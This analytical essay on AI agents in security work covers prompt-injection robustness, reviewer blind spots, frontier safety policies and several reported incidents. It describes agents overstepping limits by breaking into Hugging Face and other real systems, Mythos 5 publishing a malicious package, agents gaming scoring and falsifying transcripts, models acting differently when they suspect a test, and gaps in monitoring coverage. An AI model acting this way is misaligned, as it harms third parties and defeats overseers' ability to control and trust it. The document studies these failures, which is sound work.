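Models have also become harder to deceive. VentureBeat reported results from tests where Claude operates a computer through its screen. A single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a similar test in September, only 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, in 2 of 14 scenarios. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test Anthropic reported. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no figure.

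Models have become better at resisting these attacks, but less steadily than the best results would lead one to expect. Sonnet 5 resisted the first coding attacker better than the more capable Fable 5.1 did, partly because Anthropic's classifier had passed most of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model. The Opus 5 results also showed that a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence of how a model will do against an attacker who has had more practice. A security team therefore needs to attack its own agents repeatedly, with methods that improve as fast as the models do. Clinton's team does some of this by trying to get malicious changes past new AI reviewers. A person has to approve a new reviewer's comments until the team has reason to trust it.

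The third reply, narrow access, is the strongest when the attacker wants to use the agent's permissions. An agent that cannot reach model weights cannot hand them over, even if an attacker deceives it completely. Limiting access matters more because such misuse is hard to spot afterwards. Anthropic notes that when planted text leads an agent to leak data, the log records only a successful, authorised action.

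Narrow access does much less against an attacker who only needs the agent to miss an attack. Pandey and Bhujang's model had no tools and still missed attacks. A triage agent that is only allowed to close alerts can let an attacker in by closing the wrong one. Removing its access to chat and calendars would not prevent this and could make it more likely, because the agent would have fewer ways to check whether the supposed maintenance was real.

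## Can a defending model be trusted when nobody is attacking it?

A triage agent can fail even when nobody has planted text to mislead it. It may make an honest error, such as closing a real alert because it misread a time zone. It may overreach, pursuing its assigned task by means nobody authorised, such as opening an employee's mailbox with a password it found in a log. Or it may commit sabotage, deliberately closing a real alert because it has aims of its own.

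A second reviewer helps catch errors, and narrow access limits overreach. Sabotage is harder to deal with, because a model that wanted to cause harm could try to hide it. Errors are routine, and developers documented several serious cases of overreach in 2026, but the evidence of sabotage comes mostly from simulations.

An accident at Anthropic shows how hard it can be to tell these failures apart afterwards. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs (programs waiting or running there). Anthropic was not monitoring these agents, so people noticed only because of the deletions, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's commentary on the company's report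 of the same name. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, which would make this an honest error, but it has no record that could confirm this.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Two reviewers who each miss 10% of the flaws in a program together miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent. If the reviewers are identical and miss the same flaws, together they still miss 10%.

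Two copies of one model probably fall between these extremes. Their answers vary from run to run, but there may be some kinds of flaw that the model never recognises. If those make up a share *s* of all flaws, and each reviewer independently misses any other flaw with probability *q*, then

share of flaws that *k* reviewers miss = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*^*k*.

The table compares reviewers who each miss 10% of flaws on their own.

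| Reviewers | Independent mistakes | Shared blind spot covering 5% of flaws | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

If the reviewers share a blind spot, the third adds almost nothing, and more copies would never bring the figure below 5%. The problem is worse if the same model also writes the code and monitors the running system, because a flaw it cannot recognise may then pass every stage. Claude does all three jobs at Anthropic, though people and conventional scanning tools check some of its work.

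Clinton gives no measurements to support the claim that Anthropic's separate review agents do not share blind spots, but two results that Anthropic published in September suggest that separation helps with some biases. Both come from one of the incidents it disclosed in July, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while insisting that they were simulated. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence, one piece at a time and without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model could therefore correctly interpret evidence that the copy doing the task had misread.

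Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed this incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated. So a separate reviewer is more useful if it sees the code or the logs before the author's explanation. But using a separate reviewer doesn't help catch a flaw that the model has never learned to recognise.

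Favouritism seems to be a smaller problem. *Section 4b*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes a test of whether Claude models give higher ratings to work labelled as Claude's. The difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. But an impartial reviewer can still overlook the same flaw as the author.

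Anthropic could test Clinton's claim by planting 100 known flaws and recording which ones each agent misses. If two agents each miss ten and their mistakes are independent, they should have about one miss in common. Six in common would suggest a shared blind spot. Clinton's team may already have much of the data from its own attacks on new reviewers.

A model from another developer is likely to miss different flaws, so it can be worth adding even if it is worse. In the example above, adding a reviewer that misses 30% of flaws, independently of the first, would reduce the total missed to 3%, compared with 5.3% for a second copy of the better model. But developers train their models on much of the same public code and text, so the models are unlikely to be fully independent. An AI developer would also have to show its secret code to a competitor, or run an open-weight model on its own servers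 and accept weaker results. For the most sensitive code, the open-weight model seems the better choice.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of overreach began as a routine test in July 2026. OpenAI was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve secret data, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the tests without its usual product safeguards but intended to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

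The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some tasks turned out to be impossible. Stuck agents found a way to leave each other messages, and later a way onto the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

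OpenAI reported in its technical account that, between 10 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained internal credentials and limited private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also got into systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and into an account at another, unnamed service.

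The agents gained nothing from this. They had worked out the flags within hours by cheating, but expected the scoring program to check how they got them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test didn't check the method.

Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on for the sake of the goal. Another stopped because the task did not cover real infrastructure, but resumed when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It took the message as authorisation, although the sender had no authority to give any. Some agents refused to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. A company whose defending agents take requests from one another therefore has to specify who can authorise what, and enforce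 those rules outside the models.

METR also found that agents had looked for ways to hide their cheating from the scorer by falsifying their transcripts, the records of what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. An agent that falsifies its transcript to get a better score can mislead investigators as badly as a saboteur would.

METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that the team describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account. The counts of agents should be fairly reliable because they come largely from the message board, while conclusions about motives depend more on the models' written reasoning.

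OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI shut down the affected system only after an outage in early July, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring flagged the suspicious activity that led the company to the cause.

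### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. It held back several larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August. Meanwhile, it isolated its test environments more strictly and tightened access to model weights. It now also requires reasoning to be monitored whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation.

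OpenAI is also changing what it rewards in training. Models can now earn credit for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Other training environments teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their permissions when they find exposed passwords. This addresses the cause more directly than a stronger test environment does. OpenAI found that training had rewarded attempts to get around the rules, which became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model.

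OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI also had an accurate alert in June and let the run continue. Its new rule for the most severe alerts is therefore at least as important as better detection. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

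OpenAI also found that running the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make them more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure in these tests. Ordinary users are therefore much less likely to encounter such behavior. The benefit for a defending model is less certain because its work may require looser safeguards.

### Overreach at Anthropic

Anthropic's incident agent overreached far more mildly. It asked another agent to push a fix that it could not make itself, and human review caught the request. Clinton concludes that an agent's boundaries must account for the other agents it can reach, and should not depend on its instructions or on what people believe it can do.

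In the incident mentioned above, Mythos 5 went much further on its own. It had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. It then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a real security company's database.

In July, Anthropic attributed this and two similar incidents mainly to operational failures, since Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September, it had revised this view. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model more often acknowledged possible harm but attacked anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes this as biased reasoning combined with recklessness.

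Claude Opus 4.7 failed differently. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often. Stating the scope clearly would probably help a model like this, but it would have helped Mythos 5 less.

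Internet access was given by mistake in these incidents, but AISI deliberately allowed it in a separate test. In 9 of that test's 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol also took two unauthorised actions in AISI's tests, so using a second developer's model does not necessarily protect against overreach. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

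All the Anthropic and AISI incidents happened in cyber tests without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. But its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, so it had been wrong about these models before.

### The argument that sabotage is unlikely

Sabotage, in the sense used here, requires a goal beyond passing a test, and none of these agents appears to have had one. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found examples of sabotage in simulations, where frontier models covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Models can therefore act this way in situations researchers construct, but the simulations provide little evidence of how often they would do so at work.

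Anthropic publishes regular assessments of whether its models could cause or contribute to a catastrophe in this way, for example by corrupting safety research. The risk ratings have risen since *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

| Assessment | Main models | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
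| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model | Low |

The April rating comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). All four ratings concern catastrophic outcomes, so a "low" rating doesn't mean a defending model will rarely exceed its permissions.

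In August, Anthropic broke the risk down by type of misalignment, according to whether the company already knows about it and whether it appears across many situations or only in some. For each type,

expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm it would cause × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Anthropic argues that the misalignment it knows about would probably not lead to catastrophe. It thinks its tests are very unlikely to have missed severe, widespread misalignment, but it is less confident about misalignment that appears only in particular situations. It also expects its monitoring to catch most harmful plans in time, because a model would have to reason about such a plan and probably make several attempts.

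Much of this depends on the claim that current models are not good at hiding what they do. Anthropic's evidence is that they are poor at reasoning without writing their thoughts down and at concealing their actions. If that claim is wrong, several factors in the formula are wrong at once. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment is 1% and safeguards fail to prevent 10% of the harm, so the expected harm is 0.1% of the full amount. But a model that has hidden its aims from every test may also be good at evading monitors. If safeguards fail to prevent 80% of the harm in that case, the expected harm is eight times as high.

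In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that today's models probably lack strong abilities of this kind, but he doubts the evidence because it comes from tests that a capable model might recognize. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehavior, because it found its own hacking incidents only after OpenAI's prompted it to search. Anthropic's monitoring rates give this doubt some support. Its monitors checked about half of the text from internal agents, but only 0.2% of some other traffic in which models used tools. At the lower rate, a model would have to take about 350 suspicious actions before the monitor had an even chance of examining one.

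Another objection is that the August assessment leaves out honest mistakes. The February definition of sabotage included tampering that a model commits "inadvertently". Excluding mistakes makes the question about hidden aims clearer, but a security team also needs to know how much damage its model could do by accident, and the deleted jobs suggest that this risk is not minor.

Anthropic raised its rating mainly because of the AISI incident, whose transcripts it had not yet reviewed. It thought its formal argument probably still supported a rating of "very low". In its September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to increased uncertainty after the incidents in cyber tests. Raising the rating was reasonable, since the incidents had shown that Anthropic's tests could miss serious problems.

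In its March review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak. Its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. METR was more critical of a different part of the February assessment. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research.

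METR's point about weeks without a major incident now looks weaker, because a major incident can go unnoticed for months. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real systems during a cyber test, and Anthropic didn't discover this until August. The incident was overreach in a test, not sabotage in public use, so it doesn't refute METR's conclusion. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has powers over the company's governance, could have requested an outside review of the August assessment but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about it. METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to employees and additional transcripts.

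### Better results, and models that suspect a test

Newer models overreach much less in tests. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting targets that were off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went for these targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action.

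OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of tests. If there were 100, zero attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The test also closely resembles an incident that OpenAI had just studied and used to improve its training, so the result is better evidence that OpenAI fixed this problem than that Astra will behave well in unfamiliar situations.

Anthropic has seen a similar improvement. In tests in a deliberately weakened environment, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside that environment in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The improvement was smaller in an earlier simulation of the malicious package incident, where Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and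 Mythos 5.1 about 30%.

These results are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to detect this suspicion from the model's internal activity as well as its words. The suspicion appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behavior.

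The effect could be small or very large. Suppose Mythos 5.2 uses outside credentials only when it does not suspect a test. If it suspects one in 43% of scenarios, the measured 3.1% means a rate of about 5.4% in the rest, still far below 39%. If it suspects one in 95% of scenarios, the rate in the rest is 62%. The 43% comes from different tests and counts only suspicion that seemed to affect a choice, so it doesn't show which calculation is closer to the truth.

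A model can also behave worse when it suspects that its environment is simulated. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true. They might be more careful with real systems, or they might wrongly decide that a real system is simulated, as Mythos 5 did. A defending model could easily make that mistake, because security teams regularly stage attacks to test it. If it mistakes a real intrusion for another exercise, it may be careless with real systems, even if it behaved well in every test it didn't recognise as a test.

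## What do developers' safety policies require as capability rises?

Models that behave well in tests may not do so in real use, so developers also plan for models that misbehave or are obtained by people who would misuse them. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards. OpenAI had to apply its highest cyber threshold for the first time in August 2026, and its response is the best available evidence of how such a policy works.

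### Measure, compare, add safeguards

Most of these policies require the developer to measure what a model can do, compare the result with a threshold set in advance, and go no further until it has the safeguards that the threshold calls for. Going further can mean releasing the model, using it widely inside the company, or continuing to train it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists commitments to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

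Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI decides in advance which automated test scores would suggest that a model has reached a capability threshold. If the scores leave doubt, experts and red-teamers look more closely. An internal group of leaders then recommends whether to treat the model as over the threshold and whether to accept its safeguards as sufficient. The chief executive or their appointee makes the decision, and the board can reverse it.

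The tests should show what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so OpenAI runs them on a version that almost never refuses. This is sensible, but it makes the tests themselves risky. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking such a test, and at the time OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading developers belong to, compares what developers could tie safeguards to in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Capability is a compromise between the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, and the likelihood and size of the harm, which are what matter but are very hard to estimate.

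The Forum found that most cyber thresholds depend on whether a model can significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or whether it can carry out a whole attack alone. The Forum concedes that "significantly" has no agreed meaning, so each developer has to judge for itself.

### The three policies

OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, which means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

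- Without human intervention, it can find zero-days in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

A High model needs protection against misuse before OpenAI releases it, and protection against misaligned actions before large-scale use inside the company. It also needs many ordinary security controls, such as least privilege, approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure, staff on call around the clock, and outside audits. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified what would meet a Critical standard, the framework requires it to "halt further development".

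Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds concern known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of these weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The Forum's report, dated 13 February, listed a cyber threshold for Anthropic, but the company dropped it eleven days later in version 3.0 of its policy. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group of defenders in April, its policy therefore had no cyber threshold requiring it to do so. The company was more cautious than its own rules required, but outsiders had no written standard for judging whether it was cautious enough.

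Google DeepMind updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* to version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. The Forum quotes the framework's cyber threshold as "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", which describes the concern more than it defines something a tester could measure. The framework now also has "tracked" levels for some abilities, including stealth and situational awareness, which is a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in a test. Google DeepMind applies some protections as part of normal development, before a model reaches a threshold (Google DeepMind, 2025).

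### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of model weight theft, both in these policies and among their critics, often refer to a scale that RAND published in 2024. The scale grades a system by the strongest attackers the system could probably stop.

| Level | Attacks that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professional hackers |
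| SL3 | Attacks by criminal syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading institutions, such as state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

RAND words the top level more cautiously than the others. An SL5 system is one for which somebody could "plausibly" claim this much protection.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3. Stein-Perlman guessed in August 2025, in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, that OpenAI was slightly above SL2. These are outsiders' estimates, and companies disclose too little about their security for anyone to check them.

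Anthropic's policy recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could help develop new biological weapons or automate AI research, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally. The company thinks models could plausibly automate research by early 2027, so the gap between SL3 and SL4 could matter soon.

Insiders are a weak point in these estimates. In May 2025, just before Anthropic had to meet its own standard for protecting weights, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard covered. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In its change log, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision. Stein-Perlman objects that an outsider can often hack an insider's account, so a company vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. That seems right, and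 if so, a company could stop most criminal gangs and still fall short of SL3.

A company can also drop to a lower level on RAND's scale without changing its security, because the scale depends on what attackers can do. If a criminal gang gets a model that finds zero-days cheaply, controls that used to stop such gangs may no longer do so. A policy that requires a fixed list of controls can therefore go out of date faster than one that names the attackers the company must withstand.

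### Astra, from February to September

In December 2025, OpenAI started planning as if each new model could be High. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's models improved their scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which hackers try to retrieve hidden data, from 27% in August to 76% in November. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026 and reached the Critical threshold about half a year later.

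| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| February | Released the first model it treated as High |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development |
| 18 August | Announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI acted before it had proof. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had reached its preliminary conclusion only the night before. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Acting early was probably the most useful thing the policy achieved, because a threshold that applies only after months of confirmation would leave a dangerous model in ordinary use until then.

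By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence. In expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks. In another test, based on 20 recently disclosed flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, the model also found and used two zero-days. OpenAI still had to extrapolate from one browser and one operating system to "many" critical systems. But wrongly rating a model Critical only causes some delay, which could be far less harmful than wrongly rating it safe.

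OpenAI added four main safeguards for its own work with Astra. The first is isolation. Code that the model writes runs in a sealed environment, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls designed to keep one break-in from opening a route to the internet or other internal networks.

OpenAI also encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the weights it saves during training, so a thief who copied one would need the key to use it. This matters because an unreleased checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model but have had less safety training.

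Monitoring now covers all use of Astra with tools, including training and tests. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass worrying cases to more thorough automated investigators, which can alert staff. OpenAI estimates that the monitored work needs about 20% more computing power as a result.

Astra models must pass an alignment test before wider internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the test "blocking", meaning that a model that fails is not used. A model that passes is still restricted for a period before employees can use it more widely as a coding agent.

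Three of these safeguards mainly protect against the model's own actions, which reflects what OpenAI had just learned from the Hugging Face incident. For outside users, OpenAI focused more on preventing misuse. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also monitors Astra for misaligned actions when customers use it with tools. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had arranged the company's safeguards by stage, with containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release.

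It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its own policy. In the 2025 framework, the company predicted that it would update the framework before any model became Critical, but Astra became Critical before the update was finished. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. By then the company had resumed smaller-scale training after its two-week pause.

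On a strict reading of the policy, OpenAI should have stopped all further development until it had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that the controls it announced on 7 August were that standard. Both readings fit the text, so the policy limited OpenAI less than the words "halt further development" suggest. The company accepted what it called "great cost and delays", but the release came only 27 days after its first warning.

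### More access for people the developer trusts

Developers consider who is making a request as well as what it says, because a server's owner and a thief may use identical wording to ask for a way into the server. A classifier given only the text has to block both requests or allow both.

OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, gives verified users more capable and more permissive tools, but also checks those users more thoroughly, limits what they may use the tools on, and supervises them more closely. OpenAI first gave Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue. The company has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups that might otherwise get the tools last, such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers.

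Anthropic at first let its Glasswing partners, but not the public, use Mythos Preview. It now offers two models that have the same weights but different safeguards. Fable is for general use, and the less restricted Mythos is for vetted organisations. This lets Anthropic sell a very capable model widely without offering everyone its full cyber abilities. But anyone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos's, so Fable needs the same protection against theft.

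Trusted access depends on reliable checks on who has it. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic launched Glasswing. Stolen keys pose a similar problem, because the thief gets whatever access the developer gave the victim.

Safeguards that are too strict hurt defenders. OpenAI says its extra checks "can sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity". They may also interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a user may be able to review the action and continue. When another program is using the model, the task stops.

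A safeguard that wrongly stops tasks can be a serious problem for a defending model. If it wrongly stops one task in 200, a team whose agent runs 1,100 investigations a month, about as many as CLUE, would lose five or six of them. It would probably stop investigations of real attacks more often than those of forgotten passwords, because they contain more malicious code and more talk of break-ins. A team that relies on such an agent needs someone, or another model, to take over when it stops.

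### Why critics call the commitments vague and movable

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its original 2023 policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with separate lists of company plans and industry recommendations. Under the industry recommendations, a developer has to make a "strong argument" that the risk is low.

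*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic would judge the strength of its own argument. A company that badly wants to release a model can usually convince itself that its argument is strong. Even readers who trust Anthropic might not want every other developer to have the same freedom.

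Anthropic says it made the change because no developer controls the total risk. If one company paused and the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the paused company would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity, adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy, although readers easily got the impression that it was binding.

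The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it weakens the promise when rivals are close, which is when people would most want to rely on it. A company gives up little by pausing when it is far ahead. Anthropic still commits to delay if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That condition may never hold, because several companies are releasing new models every few months.

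The other two policies have similar exceptions. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. But it must say so publicly, the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain stronger than the competitor's. In 2025 Google DeepMind described its measures as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same, as Stein-Perlman notes. OpenAI's exception is the best of the three for outsiders, because they would at least learn that the company had lowered its safeguards.

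Vague wording in a policy makes smaller retreats from safety commitments hard to detect. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticises the High cyber threshold as vague and says the framework doesn't make clear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse must provide. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the policy of that name, welcomes its new tracked levels and a stricter security standard called Security Level 2+, but finds that the policy still relies on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

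It also matters who makes these judgments. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that in July, a month before the Astra decision, OpenAI had disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

Some revisions have made the policies stricter or clearer. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports, and in August OpenAI extended its monitoring beyond what the framework spelled out. Other changes are harder to classify. After running one round of tests three days late, Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying it wanted to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may well have improved the tests, but changing the rule so soon after breaking it invites suspicion.

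### What EU law adds

The EU's AI Act is binding, unlike the companies' own policies. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Companies can sign an accompanying code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories are expected to specify which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders.

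OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet these rules. The controls include encrypting unreleased weights, requiring more than one person's approval for sensitive actions, and running models in isolated environments with limited network access, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI must also consider at least every six months whether its safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes what the model can do, or if new integrations increase the risk.

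"Adequate" is no more precise than "significant" or "strong", but a regulator can disagree with the company's interpretation of it. The rule about integrations also covers a risk that capability thresholds largely miss. If a company connects its triage agent to the system that locks accounts, the agent could do more damage even though its capability stays the same.

### Scaling with capability and scaling with reliance

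Thresholds such as High and Critical track what a model could do if someone misused it or if it pursued a harmful goal, but not how much the company depends on it. Suppose 100 real attacks a year set off alerts, and a triage model wrongly closes 5% of the ones nobody rechecks. If the model handles 20 of the attacks alone, it misses one a year. If the company later lets it handle all 100 alone, it misses five a year, even though the model has not changed or crossed a threshold.

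The two measures can even conflict. If the company switches to a better model that misses only 2% of attacks, it will miss two a year instead of five. But the better model may also be better at breaking into systems, so the policy may require more safeguards even though the model catches more attacks. Both concerns are legitimate, and a single threshold cannot account for both.

OpenAI's framework partly accounts for how the company uses a model. Models rated High need protection against misaligned actions before large-scale internal use, so the requirement depends on how much OpenAI uses the model, but not on what it uses the model for. OpenAI must also reassess a model after significantly changing how it deploys the model. On a generous reading, letting a model close security alerts without review might count as such a change, but the framework's examples are letting users retrain the model,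 releasing its weights, and adding significant new features.

Anthropic's policy comes closest to requiring more as a developer relies more on its AI. One of its thresholds applies to AI systems that are "highly relied on" and have "extensive access to sensitive assets", if they also have some capacity for independent action and deception. A model that helps defend Anthropic could easily fit this description. Above the threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that its AI will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. The policy includes inadvertent sabotage, but most honest mistakes would do far less harm than that. For example, an agent that misread a time zone and so let thieves copy customer data would probably not breach the policy.

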